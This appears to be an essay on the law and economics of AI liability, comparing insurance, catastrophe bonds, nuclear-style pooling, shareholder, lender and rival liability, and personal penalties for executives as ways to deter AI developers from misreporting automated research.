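Cyber insurance looks more like insurance for AI. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, used it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) to argue that liability and insurance are a poor substitute for safety rules. Insurers have sold cyber policies for more than two decades but have struggled to learn which precautions prevent losses, partly because attackers change their methods. They have often relied on questionnaires that customers fill in themselves. The Travelers case shows that such a questionnaire may be of little use before someone makes a claim.

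Insurance may even have made information harder to get. In an earlier study with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others. They found that lawyers, often chosen with the insurer's approval, commonly took charge after a break-in. The lawyers discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, to keep evidence out of later lawsuits. If AI insurers encouraged developers to keep fewer records, regulators would catch fewer lies. Once the chance of detection fell below 20%, no fine could keep even the large developer honest.

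Cyber insurers became stricter once they had lost enough money. After a wave of ransomware attacks, the broker Marsh found that American cyber premiums were 130% higher at the end of 2021 than a year earlier, and many insurers began refusing customers that did not use multi-factor authentication. This counts in favour of insurance, but the change took years of frequent, moderate losses, and the first AI catastrophe might bankrupt an insurer before it could adjust.

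Trout accepts much of this criticism. He cites work by Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham on insurers that underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking. He argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to control its customers outweigh the moral hazard the cover creates. Ordinary competition between insurers may not ensure this, so he would change the market as well as require the cover.

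### Who should carry the largest losses

The proposals differ mainly in how much money would be available to pay for a disaster. That amount determines how much anyone else stands to lose from the lie, which in these examples raises the risk of disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

| Arrangement | Money available | Expected payout added by the lie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | Up to $300 million | $300,000 |
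| The American nuclear scheme | About $16 billion | $16 million |
| Commercial insurers, on Trout's estimate | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Five large developers pledging $20 billion each | $100 billion | $100 million |
| A government guarantee for the whole disaster | $10 trillion | $10 billion |

Trout argues for a requirement that applies to a few leading developers and only to catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. It would require high coverage limits and ban pure captives. The ban makes sense because a developer that insures itself through its own subsidiary is still relying on its own money, like a coal company with a self-bond. He hopes the rule would lead to a single specialist insurer for all of them, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Competing insurers would be tempted to cut prices, and none would want to pay for safety research that also helped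 its rivals' customers. Unlike Shavell's rule, this one would include developers rich enough to pay $20 billion themselves. Trout thinks they too need a check, because they are racing each other and their founders tend to be overconfident.

Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, develops the idea together with Trout and Rune Kvist. Their mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a larger market. (Trout completed the research for his longer article before he joined, and the company did not fund it.)

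A mutual would have better inspectors than an ordinary insurer, since people who use AI agents in their own research know where a rival might hide its agents. Its members would also have more to lose, because if one of the five large developers in the table understated its automation, the other four would face an added expected cost of $80 million. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that making developers share liability could itself push them to form a mutual, as many large American law firms have done.

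The members' interests would not always match the regulator's. If exposing one developer led to a limit on automated research for the whole industry, each member could lose billions, far more than the $80 million that saying nothing would cost it. Inspections would also let rivals see one another's research and give them a chance to collude, so the mutual would need outside inspectors and close attention from competition authorities.

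The oldest American mutual insurer also shows why membership might have to be compulsory. Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship in 1752, and it spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build in brick, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them because it considered the trees a fire hazard. Three years later, owners who wanted to keep their trees set up a rival that insured houses with trees.

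### The nuclear scheme

American nuclear operators must carry insurance and help pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy the most private cover available, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors and a small surcharge for legal costs, the total comes to around $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise.

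In 1957 private insurers would provide only $60 million of coverage for the nuclear industry, so Congress added a guarantee of $500 million in public money. Amendments in 1975 introduced shared payments by the operators, which gradually replaced that guarantee. AI developers could start with shared payments and no public guarantee. To match the nuclear industry's $16 billion, five developers would each have to promise a little over $3 billion, which the large developer could pay many times over.

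Operators pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, and then they all owe the same amount per reactor. A careless operator pays no more than a careful one, but all of them have a reason to monitor each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect plants and grade them. The accident was probably as much a reason for this as the insurance, since the operators could see that another one might end the industry.

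The main objection is the cap on liability. Three Mile Island cost the insurers only about $71 million, but Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, or 12 times what the American scheme could raise. Operators therefore don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. If AI developers had a similar cap of $16 billion, the large developer's expected damages from the added risk would fall from $100 million to at most $16 million. Legislators could copy the shared payments without the cap.

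Trout finds that insurance works best where victims don't have to prove fault or where the law puts all liability on one party. Nuclear law largely works this way. After a serious enough accident, operators give up many of their usual legal defences. An insurer can then estimate its losses without guessing how a jury would judge the operator's conduct.

### Catastrophe bonds

Financial markets hold much more money than insurers do. A catastrophe bond is a security whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Their money goes into safe assets, such as Treasury bills, and they earn the interest on those assets plus a premium from the company buying the cover. If the disaster doesn't happen before the bond expires, they get all their money back. Because the money is set aside in advance, nobody has to sue an insolvent company for it.

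AI Frontiers argues that such bonds could cover AI risks too extreme for ordinary insurers and could press developers to adopt tougher safety standards. A developer that investors considered reckless would have to pay them more. As with insurance, a $20 billion bond would make the added risk cost $20 million a year. But a bond might do more than insurance to encourage honest reporting, because investors would want to see the automation figures before buying. If a developer gave them the same false number it had given the regulator, the investors could sue it for securities fraud, which they ordinarily couldn't do over a confidential filing.

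The market for these bonds was worth a little over $50 billion in 2025, so a single $20 billion issue would be enormous. Many investors buy them because hurricanes don't depend on the stock market. An AI disaster might well bring share prices down, so these investors would want a higher return for taking on that risk.

The disaster that triggers payment is also hard to define. In 2017 the World Bank issued $320 million of bonds to help poor countries in a pandemic. Payment depended partly on the number of deaths and how fast cases were growing. The bonds paid out about $133 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. An AI bond's trigger would also have to establish whether AI had caused the harm, and a developer accused of causing it would control much of the evidence.

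### The government as insurer of last resort

Only a government could promise anything close to $10 trillion, and even the US government might struggle to. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private insurance, with an industry pool to cover smaller, recurring losses and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to cover extreme ones. This is almost the reverse of Trout's plan, in which the industry's own insurer covers catastrophic losses. Trout's plan is the stronger deterrent, because developers can usually pay for routine losses without help, while free federal cover for the worst losses would remove much of the insurers' reason to prevent them.

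The American government already shares the cost of terrorist attacks. After September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer businesses terrorism cover again. For a large enough attack, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. The government charges insurers no premium beforehand, so the guarantee keeps cover available but gives nobody a reason to reduce the risk.

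The programme has also been useful because the government has made insurers estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls for the government to do the same for severe AI risks. Such an exercise would probably reveal how many policies a single failure could affect, but it would reveal much less about how likely that failure was. If informed estimates of the added risk ranged from 0.01 to 1 percentage point, the fair premium for that risk on $20 billion of cover would range from $2 million to $200 million.

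*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a 2024 paper by Trout, proposes a government scheme that would charge developers for risk. Developers would have to buy a public guarantee, and the government would set each fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. For a $10 trillion disaster, a fair fee for the added risk would be $10 billion, the full expected harm. No other arrangement in the table charges nearly that much. The small developer could not pay the fee and would have to stop the research that created the risk.

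A fee that large would also give developers another reason to lie. If it depended on how much automation the large developer reported, understating the figure would save the company $10 billion on top of the $20 billion it already gains. The fine needed to deter it from lying would rise from $80 billion to $120 billion, which is more than it could pay, so the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to at least 30%. A government could avoid most of this problem by basing the fee on the computing that a developer rents, which is much harder to fake because suppliers can confirm it. However, that fee would apply to safe and dangerous research alike.

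## Making shareholders, lenders and rival developers pay

Insurers and bond investors take on a developer's risk only if someone pays them to. A law could instead make parties that already have a stake in the industry pay the unpaid part of a fine or damages award. These could be the developer's shareholders, the companies that finance it, or its rivals.

### Shareholders who owe more than they invested

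The most direct remedy for limited liability is to abolish it. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) argues for doing so when a company owes damages for a tort, a wrong such as negligence for which victims can sue. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for ordinary debts, because a lender can study a company's accounts and charge for the risk, whereas someone the company poisons has no chance to do either.

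Under their rule, the company pays first, and each shareholder then owes a share of the remainder in proportion to their holding. The rule covers only torts, so a legislature would have to extend it to fines for false reports. If it did, and a regulator fined the small developer $4 billion, the company would pay $1 billion and its shareholders the other $3 billion. A fund with 20% of the shares would owe $600 million. Like a $3 billion bond, this would raise the owners' expected loss from lying to match their gain. But the bond costs $240 million a year to finance, while shareholders would pay nothing until the regulator won a case.

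Partnerships usually follow a harsher rule, joint and several liability, under which any one partner can owe the whole debt. That would expose the richest fund to the full $3 billion and force every investor to keep track of the others' wealth. Under the proportional rule, each investor's liability depends only on its own stake. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that California applied proportional liability to shareholders from 1849 to 1931, for ordinary debts as well as torts, without any obvious damage to its economy. This shows that companies can raise money under such a rule, but not that the rule makes them careful, because torts large enough to bankrupt a big company were rare then.

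Most shareholders have no part in writing a company's reports. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that making them liable would still affect managers, who care about the share price, and that investors who might owe money would demand much more information about risk. They give the example of a company with $2 billion in net assets that causes $3 billion of damage. If lack of control excused its shareholders from the last $1 billion, it would excuse them from the first $2 billion too, since that also comes out of the value of their shares. These arguments work well for accidents, but investors can't account for a lie in a confidential filing when they value the shares unless they insist on seeing the evidence. A few venture funds with seats on a start-up's board could insist on it. Shareholder liability therefore looks most useful for small developers, which fines alone can't deter.

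It would also need a date on which liability attaches, or shareholders would sell as soon as trouble appeared. Hansmann and Kraakman would fix liability when victims sue, when managers learn that suits are highly likely, or when the company dissolves, whichever comes first. A developer with a 25% chance of being caught lying could argue that a case was never highly likely. For false reports, the filing date would be better.

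Damages for the $10 trillion disaster, however, would leave the large developer's shareholders owing $9.9 trillion, almost ten times the company's market value. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. In their example, a small investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000. The same investor would owe about $50,000 if the large developer caused the disaster and about $10 million if the small one did.

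Even if every shareholder of the large developer paid in full, the lie would still earn twice the $10 billion it would cost them on average. Victims would be far better off than under any private insurance scheme, but the developer would still lie unless it also faced a fine of at least $40 billion.

### Shares that move out of reach

Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, accepted for the sake of argument that unlimited shareholder liability was desirable but thought markets would defeat it. Investors from whom no court could collect would buy the shares of dangerous companies. Other investors could then use financial contracts to rebuild much the same portfolios without owning the shares that carried the liability.

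Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, list four ways investors might avoid shareholder liability. A company could raise most of its money through convertible bonds and other securities that behave like shares but legally aren't. A bank could set up a fund that held only one risky company's stock. Small shareholders might owe too little to be worth suing, and foreign shareholders might live where courts would not enforce the judgment.

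Hansmann and Kraakman replied that judges could treat the substitutes as shares when a company had plainly used them to avoid liability, and could hold the investors behind the special funds liable. Federal law could put all the claims in one court and charge collection costs to shareholders who refused to pay. Foreign owners were the hardest case. For risky industries, they suggested that at least 60% of shareholders should be people or well-funded institutions within reach of American courts, though they admitted that the figure was arbitrary.

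Such a rule would be awkward for AI developers, because state investment funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have already bought into leading American developers, and start-ups often raise their first money through agreements that turn into shares later. I think Grundfest is right that some investors would escape a rule that covered only shareholders, but this matters less for a false report than for a catastrophe, because the regulator needs only $3 billion from the small developer's owners. If it could reach 60% of them, it would collect $1.8 billion, and the expected penalty would rise from $250 million to $700 million. That is still less than the $1 billion gain, so the regulator would also have to raise its chance of detection to about 36%.

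In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki instead proposes making whoever controls a company liable for its torts, even if they own no shares. He argues that victims could usually collect in one lawsuit, whereas proportional liability would require thousands. But the amount they could collect would depend on the wealth of one person or parent company, and a founder with $500 million couldn't cover the $3 billion.

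### What happened when parent companies gained protection

The best measurement of what limited liability does comes from American pollution law. The Superfund law of 1980 makes those responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up. Before 1998, some regional appeal courts held a parent company liable if it controlled its subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected those tests. A parent now owes clean-up costs as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, even taking an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs isn't enough, unless a court has separate grounds for disregarding the legal separation between the two companies.

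Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the decision as a natural experiment. The decision gave parent companies new protection only in regions where courts had applied the broader tests, so plants elsewhere could serve as a comparison. The data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Akey and Appel compared plants across the two groups of regions, both among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals.

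| Outcome in the newly protected group | Change after *Bestfoods* |
|---|---|
| Toxic pollution of the ground, over five years | Up 5–9% |
| Changes to production that reduce pollution | Down 15–17% |
| Output and employment | No clear change |
| Share price of the most exposed parents, around the court hearing | Up about 1% |

The plants polluted more because they did less to prevent pollution, not because they produced more. Akey and Appel also found that the increase was concentrated among financially weak subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof theory predicts. The effect is modest, perhaps because permits and fines still applied. The plants report their own emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, so some of the rise could come from plants admitting to more pollution once doing so threatened their parent companies less, though that wouldn't explain the fall in prevention.

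The study is about parents and subsidiaries, so it applies more to a technology company that owns an AI developer than to thousands of small investors. If a company with $100 billion in payable assets owned the small developer and were liable for its reports, it could easily pay the $4 billion fine. Under *Bestfoods*, the parent might escape liability by letting the subsidiary's own managers run the research and file the figures. A reporting law should therefore make the parent liable because it owns the subsidiary, regardless of who gave the orders. Hansmann and Kraakman warn that a parent could sell 5% of the shares to escape a rule limited to wholly owned subsidiaries, so the law would have to cover partly owned ones too.

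### Owners who wait out a bankruptcy

Owners may also try to use the company's bankruptcy to settle claims against themselves. The Sackler family took about $11 billion out of Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, before the company filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Family members offered to pay back up to $6 billion if the court ended opioid lawsuits against them, even those brought by people who had not agreed. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy court could not end those lawsuits without the claimants' consent. The Sacklers had not declared bankruptcy themselves or offered most of their own wealth. The dissenting judges feared that victims would lose a settlement that most of them supported, but a revised plan that a judge approved in November 2025 raised the family's contribution to at least $6.5 billion.

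*Purdue* protects claims against owners for what they did themselves, but it doesn't make anyone liable merely for owning shares. If an investor had helped a developer mislead its regulator, the developer's bankruptcy plan could not cancel the regulator's claim against that investor without the regulator's consent. A fund that asked the developer no questions would still owe nothing, so the decision gives such funds no incentive to ask.

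### Why a liable lender can make accidents more likely

Lenders often have more money than shareholders and can refuse to finance a dangerous project. Yet Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making lenders pay for a borrower's accidents can lead to more accidents.

Suppose the small developer's owners will have $1 billion unless there is an accident, which would leave them with nothing. A safety measure costs $9 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 5% to 4%. The measure saves the owners $10 million on average, more than it costs, so they buy it.

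Now suppose the law makes the lender pay $5 billion to the victims of any accident. The lender can't see whether the developer takes precautions, so it adds a charge to the loan based on the risk it expects. If it expects a 4% risk, it has to recover $200 million on average. It can collect only when there is no accident, because an accident bankrupts the developer, so the charge is about $208 million. The owners now have only $792 million to lose. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4% therefore saves them $7.9 million on average, and they stop buying the safety measure. The risk returns to 5%, and a lender that foresees this will charge even more.

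Making the lender liable for less avoids the problem. If the lender owed only $2 billion, the charge would be about $83 million and the owners would still have $917 million at stake, enough to make the measure worth buying. In Pitchford's model, partial liability is as efficient as requiring the owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money, and victims can receive more from the lender.

Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, objected that Pitchford took the owner's wealth as given, when a liable lender might look for richer owners. In their model, full liability works well when the lender can observe both the borrower's profits and its precautions. When the lender can't observe profits, full liability makes it lend too little, and partial liability works better. Pitchford's 2001 reply to critics, also titled *How Liable Should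 a Lender Be?*, accepted that deep pockets and a lender's bargaining power weaken the harmful effect.

### Cloud companies as financiers

Cloud companies finance AI developers in several ways at once. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. An investor that takes shares would pay under a rule that makes shareholders liable. A supplier that sells computing on credit is closer to the lender in Pitchford's model, and it can recover the cost of its liability by raising its prices.

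That could weaken the fine's deterrent effect on false reporting. Suppose a cloud company had to cover whatever the small developer couldn't pay, and charged the developer an extra $200 million for the risk. The developer would have $800 million left to lose, and at a 25% chance of detection its expected penalty would fall from $250 million to $200 million. It would then have slightly more reason to lie, even though the regulator would collect the whole $4 billion if it proved the lie.

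The result would be better if the cloud company could spot the lie and refuse to supply a dishonest customer. It knows how many chips a developer rents and when they are busy, but usually not whether people or agents are running the experiments. Asking for more information could expose the company to liability if the law tied liability to supervision. In the *Fleet Factors* case of 1990, an American appeal court held that a lender could owe clean-up costs if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to be able to influence how the borrower handled waste. The judge expected lenders to monitor borrowers more closely. But a lender could also protect itself by staying out of the borrower's affairs, and in 1996 Congress restricted liability to lenders that actually take part in management.

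Cloud companies are more useful for encouraging honest reporting as a source of evidence than as guarantors. A regulator could require them to report how much computing they sell to each developer, and punish false figures with fines they could afford. If these reports raised the chance of detecting a developer's misreporting from 25% to 50%, the fine needed to deter the large developer would fall from $80 billion to $40 billion, without anyone having to guarantee another company's debts.

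### Making rivals cover the shortfall

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other developers would have to cover the rest. His model is the insurance guaranty association, which American states use when an insurer fails. The association pays the failed company's customers, up to a limit, and charges the surviving insurers. Friedman would set each developer's share by how risky it is, using a formula based on factors such as computing, model size and AI revenue. The federal body that insures bank deposits charges banks in a similar way.

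Suppose five developers like the large one belong to the scheme. If one lies and raises the chance of the $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, each of the other four now faces an added expected cost of $100 million, where before it faced none. Friedman expects developers to press one another to be careful and to agree on safety practices and outside audits. They would also have a reason to share tools for detecting and restraining dangerous AI behaviour. Such tools are easy to copy and therefore hard to profit from, but under his scheme a developer benefits when its rivals use them. Unlike a mutual insurer or the nuclear industry's pool, the scheme would leave developers to organise this themselves.

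The developer that lies still has only its own $100 billion to lose, so its expected damages stay at $100 million. Any extra deterrence has to come from its rivals. If they found and reported half of the lies the regulator missed, the detection probability would rise from 25% to 62.5%, and the fine needed would fall to $32 billion for the large developer and $1.6 billion for the small one. Rivals hire one another's staff and study one another's products, but they can't see one another's logs, and a developer that lies is unlikely to share them. The law would have to give rivals, or inspectors acting for them, a right of access.

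Legislators should not make rivals cover unpaid fines as well, because that would discourage rivals from exposing false reports. A rival that exposed the small developer's false report would help to create a $3 billion bill for itself and the others. Shared damages encourage rivals to expose the lie, because doing so makes the disaster less likely.

Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts holding the first developer responsible. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat frontier models as products and authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain.

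### Collusion, careful firms and harms too large to share

Developers that inspect one another could collude, as members of a mutual insurer could, on prices or on a definition of research automation that makes all their figures look low. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under American competition law, but he would allow an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption for sharing safety findings is reasonable, but one that covered agreements about what to tell the regulator would defeat the purpose of the inspections, because five matching false reports are harder to detect than one.

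The scheme could also bankrupt a developer that had done nothing wrong. Friedman's formula is meant to reward caution, but it uses computing, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is. A careful large developer could therefore owe many times more than a reckless small one. Adding research automation to the formula would track the danger better, but it would give developers a reason to understate how much of their research is automated, as would a government fee based on the same measure. Developers might also cut back or leave, as well-funded insurers have done in states where they might have to pay for failed competitors.

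Guaranty funds don't seem to have made insurers watch one another very closely either. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997) that insurers owned by shareholders made riskier investments after states introduced the funds. One likely reason is that customers stopped worrying about whether their insurer was sound. Losing that scrutiny from customers matters less for AI, because most victims of a disaster would not be customers of the developer that caused it.

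Friedman's main safeguard against this kind of moral hazard is that rivals pay only after the developer at fault has nothing left. He would consider exceptions, for instance if that developer were close to an important safety advance, and would then treat the rivals' money as a loan. But if rivals started paying after the first $50 billion in damages and were never repaid, the large developer's expected damages from its lie would be halved to $50 million.

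How much the scheme adds for victims depends on the size of the harm.

| Harm | Paid by the developer at fault | Paid by four rivals | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion, about the cost of Hurricane Katrina | $100 billion | $25 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $400 billion | $500 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $400 billion | $9.5 trillion |

For a disaster on the scale of Katrina, the scheme would compensate everyone. But the five developers together could not pay damages above $500 billion. A precaution that would reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would therefore save none of them any money, so they would have no more financial reason to insist on it than a single developer has today.

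## Making executives personally liable

The people who draft and approve a false report each gain only a small part of what their company gains from it. A personal penalty can therefore deter them even if it is much smaller than the fine needed to deter the company. It can also include prison, which doesn't depend on a person's ability to pay.

### What the people behind a report gain

Suppose a research manager at the large developer will lose a $5 million bonus if the regulator limits automated research. At a 25% chance of detection, a personal penalty of $20 million would cancel the manager's gain from lying. A fine that cancelled the company's gain would have to be 4,000 times as large. A founder who owns 1% of the company gains $200 million from the lie, so the founder's penalty would have to be $800 million, or 8% of the founder's $10 billion in shares.

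Fines on the company barely affect either of them. If the European Union fined the large developer the maximum of $1.5 billion, the founder's share of the loss would be $15 million. A one-in-four chance of that fine would cost the founder less than $4 million on average.

At the small developer, a founder with 20% of the shares also gains $200 million and needs to face the same $800 million loss. A $1 billion fine on the company would cost this founder $200 million, so the personal fine has to make up the other $600 million. The founder can pay it in shares, which leaves the business running, so the government has less reason to settle than it would with a fine that bankrupts the company. If the share price collapses when the lie comes out, the regulator collects less, but the founder has already lost the difference through the fall in the shares' value.

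The manager is harder to deter with a fine. With savings of $8 million, the manager can lose only $2 million on average, which is less than the bonus. According to a text on Open Casebook, prison can deter people who don't have enough wealth for a fine to deter them, but a company can't be imprisoned. *Structure of Penalties* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) treats prison as a second-best choice because it is expensive to run and takes people away from their work. The paper accepts that prison may be justified when an employee has too little money or the law sets fines too low, and both are true here.

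If the manager would give up $10 million to avoid a year in prison, a sentence of about 14 months would fill the $12 million gap that the fine leaves. A founder who put the figure at $100 million a year would need to face eight years in prison if there were no fine. These valuations are guesses. A conviction also ends many careers whatever the sentence, which is a reason to prefer likely short sentences over unlikely long ones.

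If the law requires two senior people to sign each report, the regulator needs to deter only one of them, because either can block a lie by refusing to sign. The company could replace a signatory who refused, so the law should also require departing signatories to tell the regulator why they left.

### When punishing the company is enough

A large developer that really faced an $80 billion fine would have strong reason to punish lying managers itself, through their contracts. In an encyclopedia article on FindLaw, the law professor Reinier Kraakman summarises earlier work showing that it matters little whether the law holds the company or its employee liable if both can pay and can bargain at low cost, because they will divide the cost by contract. The company's liability matters more when the possible damages far exceed what the employee owns.

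Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state should punish employees as well as companies because a company's own discipline has limits. A company can dismiss a manager and withhold pay, but a manager who loses $8 million this way still gains if lying earned them more, however large the company's fine is. The state can add fines or prison to deter such a manager. Dismissal is probably a weak threat in AI, where a rival may hire the same person within weeks.

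Their argument applies to a manager who lies against the company's wishes. When the owners want the lie, they can pay the manager to tell it. The large developer gains $20 billion, and a manager who would break even under a $20 million penalty needs only a little extra money to sign. A five-year sentence has an expected cost of only $12.5 million if the manager values each year at $10 million. Personal penalties therefore need to apply to anyone who arranges or approves such a payment, and the company should remain liable too.

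Company liability can backfire, however, if it discourages the company from checking for lies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a manager will lie to protect a bonus, with little benefit to the company. If the chance of detecting a lie is 25% and the fine is $80 billion, the company pays $2 billion on average. Better internal checks would cut the chance of a lie to 6%, but they would also leave records that raise the chance of detection to 50%. The average fine would then rise to $2.4 billion, so the company has a reason not to check. If the law halves the fine for companies that check and report what they find, the average falls to $1.2 billion and checking becomes worthwhile.

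Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, favour a mixed system in which a company would pay something for any misconduct but much less if it had monitored its staff, investigated and reported the offence. Hamdani and Klement conclude that a penalty harsh enough to destroy a professional firm can discourage monitoring. Coffee (2022) argues that the threat of prosecuting a company is useful mainly because it pushes the company to hand over the people responsible. He thinks executives can be deterred, but that prosecutors struggle to identify and convict the senior ones.

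### Signing for the figures

American and British law already hold executives liable in several ways that an AI reporting law could copy.

| Rule | What the authorities must prove | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification (US) | The signatory knew the report broke the rules | $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if wilful | Few criminal cases |
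| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US food and drug law) | The officer had the power to prevent the offence and didn't | One year in prison and usually $100,000 per offence | Occasional cases |
| Senior Managers Regime (UK) | A breach in the manager's area and a failure to take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine and a ban from the industry | Few fines |
| Pay recovery under Sarbanes-Oxley (US) | Misconduct, by anyone, led the company to correct its accounts | A year's bonus and profits on share sales | First settlement with an individual in 2007 |
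| Pay recovery under stock exchange rules (US) | The company corrected its accounts, even without misconduct | Excess incentive pay from three years | In force since late 2023 |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, know of no material falsehood in it and have assessed the company's internal controls. The leaders of a newly listed developer such as Anthropic must sign too, but the requirement covers only what the company files with the securities regulator, not a confidential report on research automation.

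The first chief executive to stand trial under the criminal provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and prosecution witnesses testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud. His signature had not made that knowledge much easier to prove, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay shareholders nearly $2.9 billion.

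Evidence on whether certification changed behaviour is mixed. Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues (2007) examined the first certificates that large companies had to file, in August 2002, and found no clear reaction in share prices, possibly because investors already knew whom to trust. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounts less after the act but relied more on real decisions, such as delaying spending, to reach profit targets. Congress changed many rules at once, so certification may explain little of this shift. AI developers could adapt similarly by moving automated research to a contractor that the reporting rules don't cover.

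Managers suffer when someone exposes their false accounts. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2006. About 93% lost their jobs, and 28% faced criminal charges and penalties. Prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. If AI executives faced the same odds, a lie with a 25% chance of detection would carry a 7% chance of criminal penalties. The study covers only people who were caught, so it can't measure how many others the threat deterred.

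California could more simply require executives to sign AI risk reports under penalty of perjury. An executive who knowingly lied could then face up to four years in prison. Legislators could add this personal penalty without creating an agency or raising any fine.

### Liability without proof of knowledge

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250 because rats had got into a warehouse. Park had told subordinates to deal with the problem. The Court held that this was no defence for someone with the authority to prevent or correct it, unless he had been powerless to do so.

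Prosecutors have since used the doctrine against executives of drug and medical device companies, among others. Four managers at the device maker Synthes went to prison for five to nine months over unauthorised trials of a bone cement. In 2016 an appeal court upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company that caused a salmonella outbreak. The cases are too few and too varied to give a good estimate of how much the doctrine deters violations.

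Applied to AI, the doctrine would make a chief executive guilty of a false report that he or she had the power to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer need evidence, such as an email, that the executive knew the report was false. But courts have accepted this partly because the sentences are short, and a one-year maximum offsets only part of the incentive to misreport. At a 25% chance of conviction, a manager who would give up $10 million to avoid a year in prison faces an expected cost of $2.5 million, half the bonus. The doctrine is better suited to making executives supervise their staff than to punishing a deliberate lie.

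*The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior* (Steinbuch, 2012) criticises the usual practice of holding only the company liable when it knowingly or recklessly sells dangerously defective products. Such sales are a narrower category than the conduct the Park doctrine covers, and they are closer to the situation of a developer whose leaders knew that nobody was reviewing their agents' work.

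### Britain's senior managers

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after it had proved difficult to hold any individual responsible for the financial crisis. Banks must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

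Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail commit a separate offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the manager knew of the risk, acted far below the expected standard and caused the failure, and no one appears to have been convicted of the offence.

Fines on executives have been rare and small. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, the former technology chief of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched computer upgrade that locked many customers out of their accounts. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine that size deters misconduct only if the executive stands to gain less than about £20,000 from it.

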